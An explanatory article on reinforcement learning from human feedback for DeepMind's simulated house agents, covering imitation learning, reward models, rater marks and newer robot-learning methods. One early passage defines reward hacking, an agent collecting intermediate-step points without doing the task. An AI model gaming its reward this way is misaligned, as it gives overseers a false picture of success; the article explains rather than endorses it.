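# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for agents that move, talk and handle objects

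## Why some tasks need a human judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of how it behaves, instead of on a score that a programmer defined beforehand. Chatbots made it famous, but researchers had already used it with systems that act, such as game characters and simulated bodies. Between 2020 and 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied it to an agent that moved around a simulated house, picked things up and talked to people. Nobody could write a program to score everything that people asked of that agent, because even very small requests can be hard to score.

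*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you." A program that scored the result would first have to recognise the request, which might be worded as "put that mug by me" or "could you bring the cup over and leave it here". It would then have to accept all the reasonable ways of doing it, such as putting the cup on the floor by your feet or on the table at your elbow, and reject bad ones, such as leaving the cup on its side or bringing it over without letting go. It would have to ignore the cup's colour unless the speaker mentioned it. It would also need a definition of "near". DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), a plain-language account of the same project, shows how such a definition can go wrong. If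 someone asks for a ball close to a box, the closest place is inside the box, which is probably not what they meant.

It is possible to write *some* rule, of course, and the researchers did. For their first simulated world, Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, wrote six scripted probe tasks, meaning tests with a generated instruction and a hand-written program that detects success. One of them is almost the cup request. The instruction had the form "Put an X near a Y", the program made sure that no X started out within a metre of any Y, and the score was

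$$
\text{score} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } d_t(X,Y) \le 1 \text{ m at any moment } t \text{ within 2 minutes} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $d_t(X,Y)$ is the smallest distance between an X and a Y at time $t$. Read literally, this rule passes an agent that carries the teddy bear past the bed without ever putting it down.

The rule also counts many human attempts as failures. Human players scored 65% on the same task, with no feedback on whether they were succeeding. They scored 73% on naming the colour of an object and 93% on lifting a named object, their best result of the six tasks. Carelessness presumably explains some of the failures, but the researchers noted that the players' sense of having finished a task did not always match the programmed one. Adults using their own idea of "near" are unlikely to fail to put a toy near a bed one time in three.

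The other scripted tests were also hard to score by rule. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) reported low scores on colour questions and attributed much of the problem to the list of accepted answers, since people may call the same colour "blue", "cyan" or "sky blue". Correcting the scoring rule for counting questions after the fact changed the score by up to 30%. For lifting, somebody has to decide how high is high enough, and whether a table has to go as high as a duck. It is hard to see what the rule would be for a question like "what are you looking at right now", an example from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022).

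A poorly designed score does more harm in training than in testing, because the agent gets better at whatever the score measures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way this happens. The agent succeeds too rarely to learn from success alone, so the designer adds points for intermediate steps, and the agent collects those points without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the people who set the task wanted.

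Abramson and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained one agent directly on the programmed scores of the six probe tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged how it handled instructions that other people had made up. The researchers guessed that it could not cope with the variety of things people ask for.

### The basic terms

The *agent* is the system that acts, and the *environment* is everything it acts in, here a simulated house with another player in it. At each step the agent receives an observation (an image, plus any words someone has typed) and takes an action. Its *policy* is the function that maps its observations so far to its next action. Here the policy is a neural network, usually written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. This notation means the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$, given all the observations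 up to $t$. An *episode* is one recorded session, and its sequence of observations and actions is a *trajectory*.

A *reward* is a number that scores what the agent has just done. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. *Imitation learning* needs no reward, because it trains the policy to act as people did in recorded episodes. The DeepMind researchers used its simplest form, *behavioural cloning* (BC), in which the network learns to predict the action the person took next. A *reward model* is a network trained on human judgements whose output serves as the reward, which makes reinforcement learning possible when nobody can program the score.

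### The Playroom and the Playhouse

DeepMind's first environment, the Playroom of 2020, was a single L-shaped room built in Unity, a commercial game engine. The software rearranged it for every episode. The longest walls measured between 6 and 10 metres, the doors and windows changed position, and the room held two to four pieces of furniture and some small objects. There were 23 kinds of small object, including mugs, rubber ducks, hairdryers and toy helicopters, in ten colours and three sizes.

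The agent saw all this from a first-person view, in images only 96 pixels wide and 72 high. It could move, look around, grab or drop an object, and type words from a vocabulary of about 550. People controlled the same kind of body with a keyboard and mouse, and typed into a chat box. Abramson and colleagues (2020) hoped the research would one day carry over to physical robots, but chose a simulation to avoid the difficulties of hardware.

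The Playhouse, which succeeded the Playroom in 2021, had several adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. Agents could also rotate, push and pull objects. Episodes lasted five minutes, long enough for about four instructions in a row, whereas Playroom episodes lasted two minutes at most and usually had one task.

Both environments had two players. The *setter* looked around, thought of an instruction or a question, and typed it. The *solver* carried out the instruction or answered the question. People played both roles in the first recordings. When people later tested and trained the agent, it played the solver.

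In one exchange from the Playroom recordings, the setter was looking at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table, found a blue keyboard there, and lifted that. Abramson and colleagues (2020) counted the episode as a success, which seems right, since the keyboard was also next to the table. A program with the aeroplane set as the target would have marked the episode as a failure.

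In this research, "open-ended" means that people choose the tasks as they go, in ordinary language. In StarCraft, by contrast, winning is defined before training starts and a program can tell who won, even though the game is very hard. In the Playhouse, nobody had a list of tasks in advance. Many setters worked from a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", because the researchers feared that people would otherwise settle into a few habitual requests. Other setters had a nearly free choice.

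Setters worded the instructions themselves, and the 2021 dataset contains 778,808 different ones. One setter told the solver to use any object to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled somewhere near a clock. A programmer could perhaps write a success check for that instruction, with its own definitions of "hit" and "near", but the check might never be useful again.

### The training cycle

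The agent of 2022 came out of a cycle with five steps, in which the last step leads back to the second.

1. Pairs of people play as setter and solver, and a policy learns from the recordings by behavioural cloning. DeepMind is blunt about the need for this step: without it, agents move at random and speak nonsense, and people can hardly give them useful feedback.
2. People play as setters with this agent as the solver.
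3. Raters watch a portion of the recordings from the solver's point of view and put marks on individual moments, positive where the agent made progress towards the instructed goal and negative where it made a mistake or slipped back. For the cup request, picking up the cup would earn a positive mark and so would setting it down beside the speaker, while picking up a plate would earn a negative one.
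4. The researchers fit a reward model to the marks. Its input is the episode up to a given moment and its output is a single number, the utility $U$, which ought to rise where a rater would see progress and fall where a rater would see a mistake.
5. The agent practises in the simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the utility. People then play with the improved agent, raters mark the new recordings, and the researchers update the reward model.

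The agent gets its rewards from a reward model instead of directly from human raters because reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step of a great many practice episodes, and no team of raters could score them all. Once the model exists, the agent can also practise on episodes that nobody has marked.

People can only give feedback on behaviour they have seen, so the reward model is most reliable for behaviour close to that of the agent they watched. As training changes the agent, its behaviour becomes less like the behaviour the feedback covers. Abramson and colleagues (2022) therefore call such reward models "local" and expect to need more feedback as training goes on.

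The main agent came from a single pass through the five steps. The loop ran a second time only for tower-building tasks, as a proof of concept.

### How feedback training of chatbots differs

Training a chatbot on human feedback follows much the same plan. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The important difference is how people give their judgement. A developer can send a chatbot the same prompt twice and ask a person which answer is better. Because the prompt is identical, any difference in quality comes from the answers.

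Abramson and colleagues (2022) compared an earlier moment with a later moment of the same episode, using raters' marks to decide which was better. Different sessions in the Playhouse were hard to compare because each had its own arrangement of rooms, conversation and tasks. A rater would have had little basis for deciding whether fetching a duck in one session was better than counting chairs in another. Even if two sessions started from the same state, they would diverge over a long interaction, and with a physical robot someone would have to put every object back before the second attempt.

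Chatbot developers also rely on human judgement for only some tasks. Lambert separates preference training, which mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, from a newer kind of reinforcement learning for problems where a program can verify the answer, such as a sum. The scripted probe tasks ran into the same limit, because a program has no good way to check whether a cup is near enough to the person who asked for it.

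### Where the method came from

The idea is much older than the Playhouse. Kaufmann and colleagues count work by Isbell and colleagues in 2001 among its early forms, along with TAMER, a 2009 method in which an agent learns from a human trainer's rewards. In 2011 two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently proposed that agents learn from comparisons between behaviours, so that people would no longer have to score each one. Christiano and colleagues applied comparisons to deep neural networks in 2017, in a paper that researchers now often cite as the start of RLHF, although it used the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning. DeepMind then published papers on the Playroom in 2020, the Playhouse in 2021, and in 2022 a new method of testing the agents, followed by the feedback training itself. In all of these papers people judged the agents, whereas for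 SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent, AI models set tasks and judged the attempts.

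## Why training starts by imitating people

DeepMind's training cycle starts with recordings of people because, as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues, feedback is close to useless to an agent that cannot do anything yet. An untrained agent asked to lift a duck will move at random until the time runs out, and a rater will mark the attempt as a failure. The next few hundred attempts will get the same mark, so the agent cannot learn which of its random movements were better than the others.

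### How much a yes or no can teach

Information theory puts a number on this. The *entropy* of a verdict, measured in bits, is how uncertain you are about it before you hear it. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the entropy of a yes/no verdict is

$$
H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)
$$

The verdict cannot carry more information about the agent's behaviour than this:

$$
I(B;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B) \le H(Y)
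$$

Here $B$ is what the agent did in the episode, $Y$ is the verdict, and $I(B;Y)$ is how much you learn about one from knowing the other. $H(Y \mid B)$ is how uncertain the verdict still is after you have watched the episode, for example because raters disagree. It cannot be negative, so it can only reduce the information.

| Agent's success rate | Most that one verdict can carry | Average attempts per success |
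|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 |
| 89% | 0.5 bits | 1.1 |

About 88 verdicts on the agent in the top row give as much information as one verdict on the agent that succeeds half the time. Yes/no verdicts also give less information when the agent is very good, as in the bottom row, because the rater nearly always says yes.

The researchers gave the example of an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Playroom episodes between people lasted 55 seconds on average, so at that length the agent would need about 15 hours of play for one success. An untrained agent may need even longer, since the researchers put its real chance of success in the Playroom at close to zero.

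### Why the agent has to reach the right states

The argument also draws on the *performance difference lemma*, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) counts among the most basic tools of reinforcement learning theory. It breaks the gap between two policies down into differences between single actions:

$$
V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_{s} \pi^*(s) \sum_{a} \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)
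$$

- $\pi^*$ is the expert, here a competent person, and $\pi$ is the agent.
- $V^{\pi^*}$ and $V^{\pi}$ are the average values that the two achieve.
- $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the expert is in state $s$.
- $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ and $\pi(a \mid s)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the agent choose action $a$ in that state.
- $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on with the agent's own policy.

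Suppose bringing someone a cup takes two decisions, picking it up and then putting it down beside them. The expert always gets both right. The agent picks up the cup one time in ten and, when it is holding the cup, puts it down properly one time in ten. It therefore succeeds 1% of the time, and the gap between the expert's success rate and the agent's is 0.99.

The expert passes through both states once per episode, so each counts once. Picking up the cup is worth only 0.1 to this agent, because it will probably fail at the next step, so the first state contributes $(1 - 0.1) \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Putting the cup down properly is worth 1, so the second state contributes $(1 - 0.1) \times 1 = 0.90$. Most of the gap therefore comes from the second state, which the agent reaches in only one attempt out of ten. In the other nine, a rater can't give it feedback on putting the cup down.

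The lemma alone doesn't show which skill matters most, because it holds for any two policies and you can swap their roles. After the swap, you weight the states by how often the *agent* visits them, and $Q$ measures what would happen if the expert took over. The gap is still 0.99, but now 0.90 of it comes from failing to pick up the cup. The untrained agent struggles because it gets feedback only in states it visits, and it has to behave well already to visit the useful ones.

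If the agent chose actions with the same probabilities as people do in the states that people visit, every term in the formula would be zero and the gap would disappear. Recordings of people contain the data needed to learn those probabilities. The researchers therefore proposed building a *behavioural prior*, a policy that responds much as a person would, before training with human evaluations.

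### Behavioural cloning and its errors

For a batch of $B$ recorded episodes, behavioural cloning minimises the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}^{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid o_{n,\le t})
$$

where $a_{n,t}$ is the person's action at time $t$ of episode $n$, and $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything they had observed by then. If the network gave that action a probability of 50%, the moment adds 0.69 to the loss. At 1% it adds 4.6.

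This loss comes from the broader aim of making the agent produce each whole trajectory with the same probability as people do. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of training because the network's weights don't affect how the environment responds to an action, such as how a cup falls when the agent drops it.

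The agent never acts during this training, which saves a lot of trial and error but also keeps it from experiencing the results of its own mistakes. If it later drops the duck behind a sofa, which people rarely did, the recordings contain few examples of what to do next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on the damage:

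$$
J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon
$$

$J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and $\varepsilon$ is how often the cloned policy departs from the expert's choice in the states the expert visits. People took 28 seconds on average to complete a Playroom task, which is 420 actions at the agent's rate of 15 a second. If the agent erred once in 1,000 actions ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) and each error affected only its own step, the expected cost would be $\varepsilon T = 0.42$. The bound allows a cost of up to $\varepsilon T^2 = 176$, because one early error can leave the agent lost for the rest of the episode.

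Real tasks are often more forgiving, since a person can usually pick up a dropped duck. Ross and colleagues show that the gap between the agent's performance and the expert's grows roughly in proportion to $T$ if the agent is accurate in the states it reaches itself and an expert could quickly recover from any single error. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for this accuracy by letting the learner act and asking the expert what they would have done in each state. That would be awkward in the Playroom, where the expert would have to supply the right mouse and key movements, many times a second, for a body they were not controlling.

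The quadratic bound can also be too pessimistic for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which DeepMind used. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with this loss, the dependence on episode length can be linear if the same policy applies at every step, the network can represent the expert, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Human players don't meet the last condition, and the paper also shows that for experts who vary, quadratic growth can remain unless errors are easy to recover from.

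### Rewarding human-like states

To teach the agent to recover, DeepMind added generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had introduced the method for simulated bodies. A separate network, the *discriminator*, looks at a stretch of play and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from a person. The agent then receives the reward

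$$
r(s) = -\ln\big(1 - D(s)\big)
$$

The agent receives a reward of about 0.11 for a stretch of behavior that the discriminator rates 10% likely to be human, and 2.3 for one it rates 90% likely. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the agent's behavior from people's, while the agent is trained to make that harder. In theory, training settles when the agent visits each state as often as people do and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

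Ho and Ermon's discriminator compared states and actions together, but DeepMind's saw only states, in practice short sequences of images and words, because behavioural cloning already handled the actions. The agent practises in the simulator with the discriminator's reward, so it can learn to return from an unusual situation to one that people would be in.

In one episode the setter asked the solver to put a white robot on the bed, and the reward rose when the solver found the robot and again when it placed the robot on the bed. The researchers then showed the discriminator the same episode with a different colour in the instruction, and most of that reward disappeared. The discriminator had evidently learned something about whether the behaviour fitted the request.

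The researchers also used GAIL in a small test of their argument that rewards are better at improving a competent policy than at creating one. They collected 40,498 successful human episodes of putting a named object on a bed and trained several agents on them. The agent trained by GAIL without behavioural cloning never improved on its random starting behaviour, even though it got a reward at every step without a human having to watch its attempts. The agent trained by behavioural cloning alone put objects on the bed but apparently chose them at random. Combining the two methods worked reasonably well. These results fit the argument, but they cover only one simple task and one kind of learned reward.

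### What imitation achieved in the Playroom

The full Playroom dataset contained 610,608 two-player episodes, with 320,144 distinct setter utterances. The researchers used 24 basic prompts and up to 10 modifiers, such as a request to refer to objects by colour. They estimated the total at about two years of interaction. At 55 seconds each, the episodes add up to just over one year, so the researchers presumably counted both players' time.

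The researchers trained several versions of the agent to see what each component added. The *auxiliary losses* were extra training tasks, such as judging whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. *Setter replay* used a recorded human setter's actions in half of the solver's practice episodes, so that the solver did not depend entirely on instructions generated by another partly trained agent. Raters then watched recordings and judged whether the solver had succeeded.

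| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning without vision, or without language | under 5% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20% |
| Behavioural cloning and auxiliary losses | 37% |
| The same with GAIL | 47% |
| The same with GAIL and setter replay | 57% |
| People | over 90% |

The best agent did about as well with live human setters, at 59%. By the entropy argument, a verdict on an agent that succeeds 57% of the time can carry 0.99 bits, nearly the maximum. Imitation had made the agent good enough for raters' verdicts to be informative.

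The agents trained with GAIL were worse than the others at predicting what people did next in recordings held back from training, but better at carrying out instructions. The prediction error that behavioural cloning minimises is evidently a poor guide to how useful an agent is.

The agents also did more than memorise episodes. The researchers removed every training episode containing an orange duck, about 23,000 in all, but kept those with other orange objects or ducks of other colours. An agent trained on the rest could lift an orange duck on request almost as reliably as one trained on all the episodes.

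### The Multimodal Interactive Agent

A year later, DeepMind simplified the method. The Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA), described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, used neither GAIL nor hidden information from the simulator. It learned from 2.94 years of recorded play in the Playhouse, nearly three times as long as the Playroom recordings.

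MIA had about 57 million parameters, which is tiny beside a modern chatbot. Information passed through it as follows.

1. An image network turned each picture into a grid of 24 by 18 vectors, each summarising one patch of the view. The agent split incoming text into pieces from a vocabulary of 4,000 and turned each piece into a vector too.
2. A transformer, the type of network that language models use, combined the image and text vectors, so that "blue duck" could be matched with a blue patch.
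3. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, served as memory.
4. Separate output networks chose words and movements.

The one auxiliary exercise that MIA kept was matching pictures with words, through a *contrastive* loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}^{\text{CR}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[\ln D_\theta\big(o^{V}_{n,t}, o^{L}_{n,t}\big) + \ln\Big(1 - D_\theta\big(o^{V}_{n,t}, o^{L}_{\text{shift}(n),t}\big)\Big)\Big]
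$$

$o^V$ is the image, $o^L$ is the language, and $D_\theta$ is the network's estimate of whether they belong together. The subscript $\text{shift}(n)$ means the words come from a different episode in the batch. To do well, the network has to learn what the words refer to. For example, an image from an episode about lifting a red robot will often have something red in the middle, while one from an episode about counting chairs probably won't.

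MIA also acted in short bursts, taking in a new observation only once every eight steps and producing eight consecutive movements each time. The paper gives a rate of 3.75 observations a second, which works out at 30 movements a second, twice the 15 it gives for acting without bursts. An otherwise similar agent that made a fresh decision for every movement did worse, despite having 66 million parameters. The researchers were not sure why. They suggested that observations eight steps apart differ more than consecutive ones, which may make learning easier, or that the agent learned reusable sequences of movements.

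People who gave MIA live instructions, without trying to make it fail, judged it successful a little over 70% of the time, which was 75% of the rate for human solvers. (The paper's abstract gives 75% as the success rate itself.) More data and larger models both improved its results with people. Stopping training when MIA best predicted held-back recordings made it worse, which is another reason to be wary of judging these agents by how well they predict.

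MIA could not handle a new verb without training, but about one additional hour of demonstrations of people clearing tables and shelves was enough for it to learn "clear" almost perfectly. It needed less than 12 hours of demonstrations to learn a new object, a drum.

Imitation limits how well an agent can perform, though. The recordings include people's spelling mistakes, clumsiness and lapses of attention, and behavioural cloning copies those along with everything else. It cannot separate the behaviour people wanted from the behaviour they didn't, and the researchers expected human feedback to help with this.

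### Agents that learned from feedback alone

The best evidence against the argument is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), published three years before it. The agents in that paper learned from human judgements, with no demonstrations. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Between 15 minutes and 5 hours of this feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of it.

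Comparing attempts avoids the entropy problem. Two attempts at walking may both end in a fall, but if the agent leaned forward first in one of them, a person can say which was better. That answer can provide up to one bit of information even when the agent never succeeds. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged this in 2020 but expected learning to stall early on, when nobody can see any improvement.

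Whether training stalls without imitation probably depends on the task. In the simulated robot tasks, each agent had a single goal and a reward built from simple functions of distance, position and speed, so slightly better movement was visible within a second or two. A Playroom agent had to respond to hundreds of thousands of differently worded requests. Two untrained agents asked to count the chairs would wander around and say nothing sensible, so a rater would have little basis for preferring one.

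Demonstrations were also unusually easy to get in the Playroom, because people controlled the same body as the agent. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a method for behaviour that people can recognise but not perform, such as moving a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. But Ibarz and colleagues extended that method in 2018 by pretraining the agent on human demonstrations, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes.

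Feedback can sometimes train an agent from scratch. The argument for starting with imitation is much more convincing when people give yes/no verdicts on long tasks described in ordinary language, because early attempts all look equally bad.

### Pretrained models as the starting point

Robot researchers now often begin with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a pretrained vision and language model trained further to output actions. It has already learned from internet data what a duck looks like and what "beside" means, whereas MIA had to learn these things from people playing in the Playhouse. Imitation still usually comes next, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes the standard step as training the model to match an expert's actions several at a time, much like MIA's bursts of eight.

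Reinforcement learning can then improve on the imitation. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results from Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning raised the success rate from about 78% to 94% in familiar conditions and from about 55% to 75% in unfamiliar ones. In the newer paper's repeat of the experiment, the imitation-only model did better than the one Liu and colleagues reported, but still clearly worse than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

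The entropy problem returns whenever the starting policy fails completely. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the policy never succeeded from some starting arrangements of a task, so every attempt earned the same negative reward and reinforcement learning had no differences in reward to learn from. The solution was to run the policy several times from each arrangement and ask human experts for demonstrations only where it never succeeded.

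Another way round this is to learn more from failed attempts. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a vision-language model identifies what the robot actually did in each failed attempt, such as putting the wrong object in the bowl. The robot then trains on that attempt as a success at the task it accidentally completed, alongside the original task. A real robot arm trained this way went from 0% to 56% success within 160 attempts. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against others in its group, reached 22%. The hindsight method depends on the robot doing something worth describing when it fails, which is common with a pretrained policy but would be rare with one that moves randomly.

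## Collecting interactions and human judgements

DeepMind researchers first used imitation to train an agent that could often do what people asked. They then recorded it at work and had people judge the recordings. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the resulting dataset, which contains 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes. At five minutes each, the episodes add up to about three and a half years of play.

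### Three kinds of episode

In *human-human* episodes, two people played as setter and solver, as in the recordings used for imitation. These episodes mostly show the solver doing the right thing for long stretches.

In *human-agent* episodes, a person gave instructions to an agent trained by imitation. The reward model needs these episodes because it will have to score the behaviour of agents, which make mistakes that people rarely make. In an example from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, the agent was told to take a pillow and touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. It picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it.

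In *human-agent-human* episodes, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint. The researchers called this person the co-pilot and the arrangement *shared autonomy*. When the agent failed in some obvious way, the co-pilot took control of its body, finished the task and handed control back.

These episodes contain a mistake followed by its repair, in the same room and under the same instruction. If the agent brings the wrong duck and the co-pilot swaps it for the right one, a rater can mark the mistake negative and the repair positive. The repair also starts from a situation the agent reached through its own actions. DAgger covers such situations too, but its expert has a harder job than a co-pilot, who only has to play the game for a while.

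When a co-pilot stepped in, nobody found out whether the agent would have recovered by itself. Co-pilots also had to decide which failures were obvious enough to act on, so they presumably let many small mistakes go.

While the co-pilot was in control, the software blocked the agent's own actions and fed it the co-pilot's actions as if it had chosen them, because the agent's next action depends on its memory of what it has seen and done. Suppose the agent was walking towards the pantry when the co-pilot turned it round and picked up a duck. If the agent's memory contained only its own choices, it would regain control with a record of walking forwards, images of turning round, and no record of picking up the duck in its hand. Including the co-pilot's actions makes the agent's memory of what it did match what it saw, so it can continue from there.

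The recordings also show who was in control at each moment, which helped the researchers find difficult situations for tests. In later training, the agent imitated only the human-human episodes, so the co-pilots' repairs influenced it mainly through the reward model.

### How prompts varied the instructions

As in the Playroom, setters worked from prompts and modifiers. The list for human-agent episodes has 15 prompts for instructions, 10 for questions, and 10 modifiers. Setters typed all the instructions in the table below, but the researchers did not publish the prompt behind each one, so the table matches instructions to prompts by their wording.

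| Prompt: ask the other player to... | Modifier | Instruction that fits |
|---|---|---|
| push an object around using another object | refer to objects by colour | "Push peach tissue with blue book in rest room" |
| move a group of objects into a simple arrangement | use shape words | "Arrange 4 pointy objects in a square shape in the bed room" |
| hand you something | refer to objects by location | "Hand me a cushion from bedroom which is right of bed" |

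Without a modifier, a setter can just name the nearest object. An agent could then do well by recognising objects and ignoring most of the sentence. In the earlier Playroom research, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* found that modifiers made setters' language more varied and encouraged them to mention colour and position. Modifiers also ensured that the data included wordings people might seldom choose. For example, setters recorded more than 6,000 episodes of colour questions after being asked to try words like "not" and "isn't".

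*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. Prompts reduce this problem by fixing the type of task, although a setter who has to ask for something to be lifted can still pick an easy object.

The researchers also asked some setters to make requests they thought the agent would struggle with. Many avoided naming objects. One typed "Bring me 2 water swimming objects", presumably meaning ducks or boats, and another described a potted plant as the thing we pour water on. A setter told the agent to eat two fruits from the pantry, although it could not eat.

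### Placing the marks

Raters watched the video alongside the dialogue, moving the mouse left or right to wind it backwards or forwards. They clicked to place a positive or negative mark at any moment they chose, and averaged 14 marks per five-minute episode.

Human raters marked progress as positive, and clear mistakes and irrelevant actions as negative. The researchers illustrated this with the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom".

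| Positive marks | Negative marks |
|---|---|
| Picking up the orange duck | Picking up anything else |
| Going into the bedroom | Wandering into a different room |
| Putting the duck on the shelf | Putting the duck somewhere else |
| | Saying random words |
| | Knocking over other objects |

The setter never asked the solver to leave the other objects standing, but most people would take that for granted. Raters also need common sense to apply the rule about rooms. If the duck is in the living room, the solver has to go there first, and a rater who applied the rule literally would penalise it for fetching the duck.

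In dialogue, raters marked each thing the solver said as positive or negative. If the setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room, and there is, "Yes" earns a positive mark and "No" a negative one. Relevant questions also earn positive marks, such as "The white or the red one?" in reply to "Put the ball in the box". If the setter answers that it's the red one and the solver says "Three beds", the mark is negative.

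Raters saw only what the solver had seen, so they could not always check an answer. If a solver said there was no rocket after looking at half the room, a rater could not rule out a rocket in the other half.

Raters may also put marks in the wrong place. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had a person with a software-engineering background read 40 runs by an AI agent, 30 of them failures, and label where things went wrong. The person avoided flagging successful runs, but most of the labels fell where the agent's probability of success had already dropped, or where it didn't change. Similarly, a rater in the Playhouse might not notice a solver knocking the orange duck behind a wardrobe, and might instead put the negative mark a minute later, when the solver picks up the wrong duck. The paper's experiment had only one human labeller, though, and finding the cause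 of a failure is harder than noticing that something has gone well or badly.

### Five kinds of judgement

Marks are one of several ways to judge an agent, and each way asks something different of the person.

| Judgement | What the person does | What the agent can learn from it | Reset needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an episode | Watches it and answers yes or no | At most one bit, with no sign of where the attempt went wrong | No |
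| Choice between two episodes | Watches both and picks the better one | At most one bit, but possibly useful even if both failed | Often, to make the two comparable |
| Marks in time | Watches one episode and clicks on good and bad moments | Several changes for better or worse, and roughly when they happened | No |
| Drawn reward curve | Draws how well the agent is doing throughout | How good every moment was, if people draw consistently | No |
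| Correction | Watches live and takes over | One way of putting the mistake right | No |

A *verdict* is simple, but it doesn't show how much of a task the robot completed. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) used an AI model to estimate this from video. In tests on physical robots, a model called Spirit v1.5 never succeeded, while StarVLA-α succeeded in 1.8% of attempts, so verdicts alone would rank StarVLA-α higher. Yet Spirit got at least halfway in 29% of its attempts, compared with 15% for StarVLA-α.

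*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that researchers often prefer to have people choose between two episodes because they assume comparing is easier than scoring. Scoring may not be very hard either. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated agents and then filled in the NASA TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Their answers suggested that they generally didn't find the rating difficult. However, they used the scale unevenly, and some put only one clip in certain categories.

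The easiest judgements to give may not be the most useful. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a study in which ten experts spent 21 minutes comparing behaviours in pairs and another 21 minutes using an interface for comparing whole groups. The experts found pairs easier to use, but the group interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. This is weak evidence, because if each interface were equally likely to produce the better policy, the group interface would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

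DeepMind decided against having raters compare pairs of Playhouse sessions because long sessions are hard to compare. Attempts at a single instruction are easier to compare. The Playhouse software could restore a recorded situation exactly, and for testing, the researchers had each agent attempt the same instruction ten times from the same point. Raters could have compared those attempts. The researchers did not test marks against such comparisons, so their case for marks is mostly practical. It is stronger for physical robots, which are harder to reset.

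DeepMind had tried a *drawn reward curve* in the Playroom. Raters drew a line that rose and fell with the player's performance, but this was slow, and the researchers struggled to get consistent curves across raters and kinds of task. They settled for a single spike at the moment of success. They also limited recordings to 60 seconds, because longer ones demanded more concentration and a steadier hand. The marks used in 2022 recover some of the lost detail without requiring raters to choose the line's height.

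A newer way to get consistent curves is to define the milestones beforehand. In *ACAP* (2026), people watch a robot put four flowers in a vase, without knowing which policy is controlling it, and mark the first frame where each flower is in place. Each flower adds 25% to the progress score. Two raters should produce nearly the same curve, but somebody has to write milestones for every task, which would be infeasible in the Playhouse.

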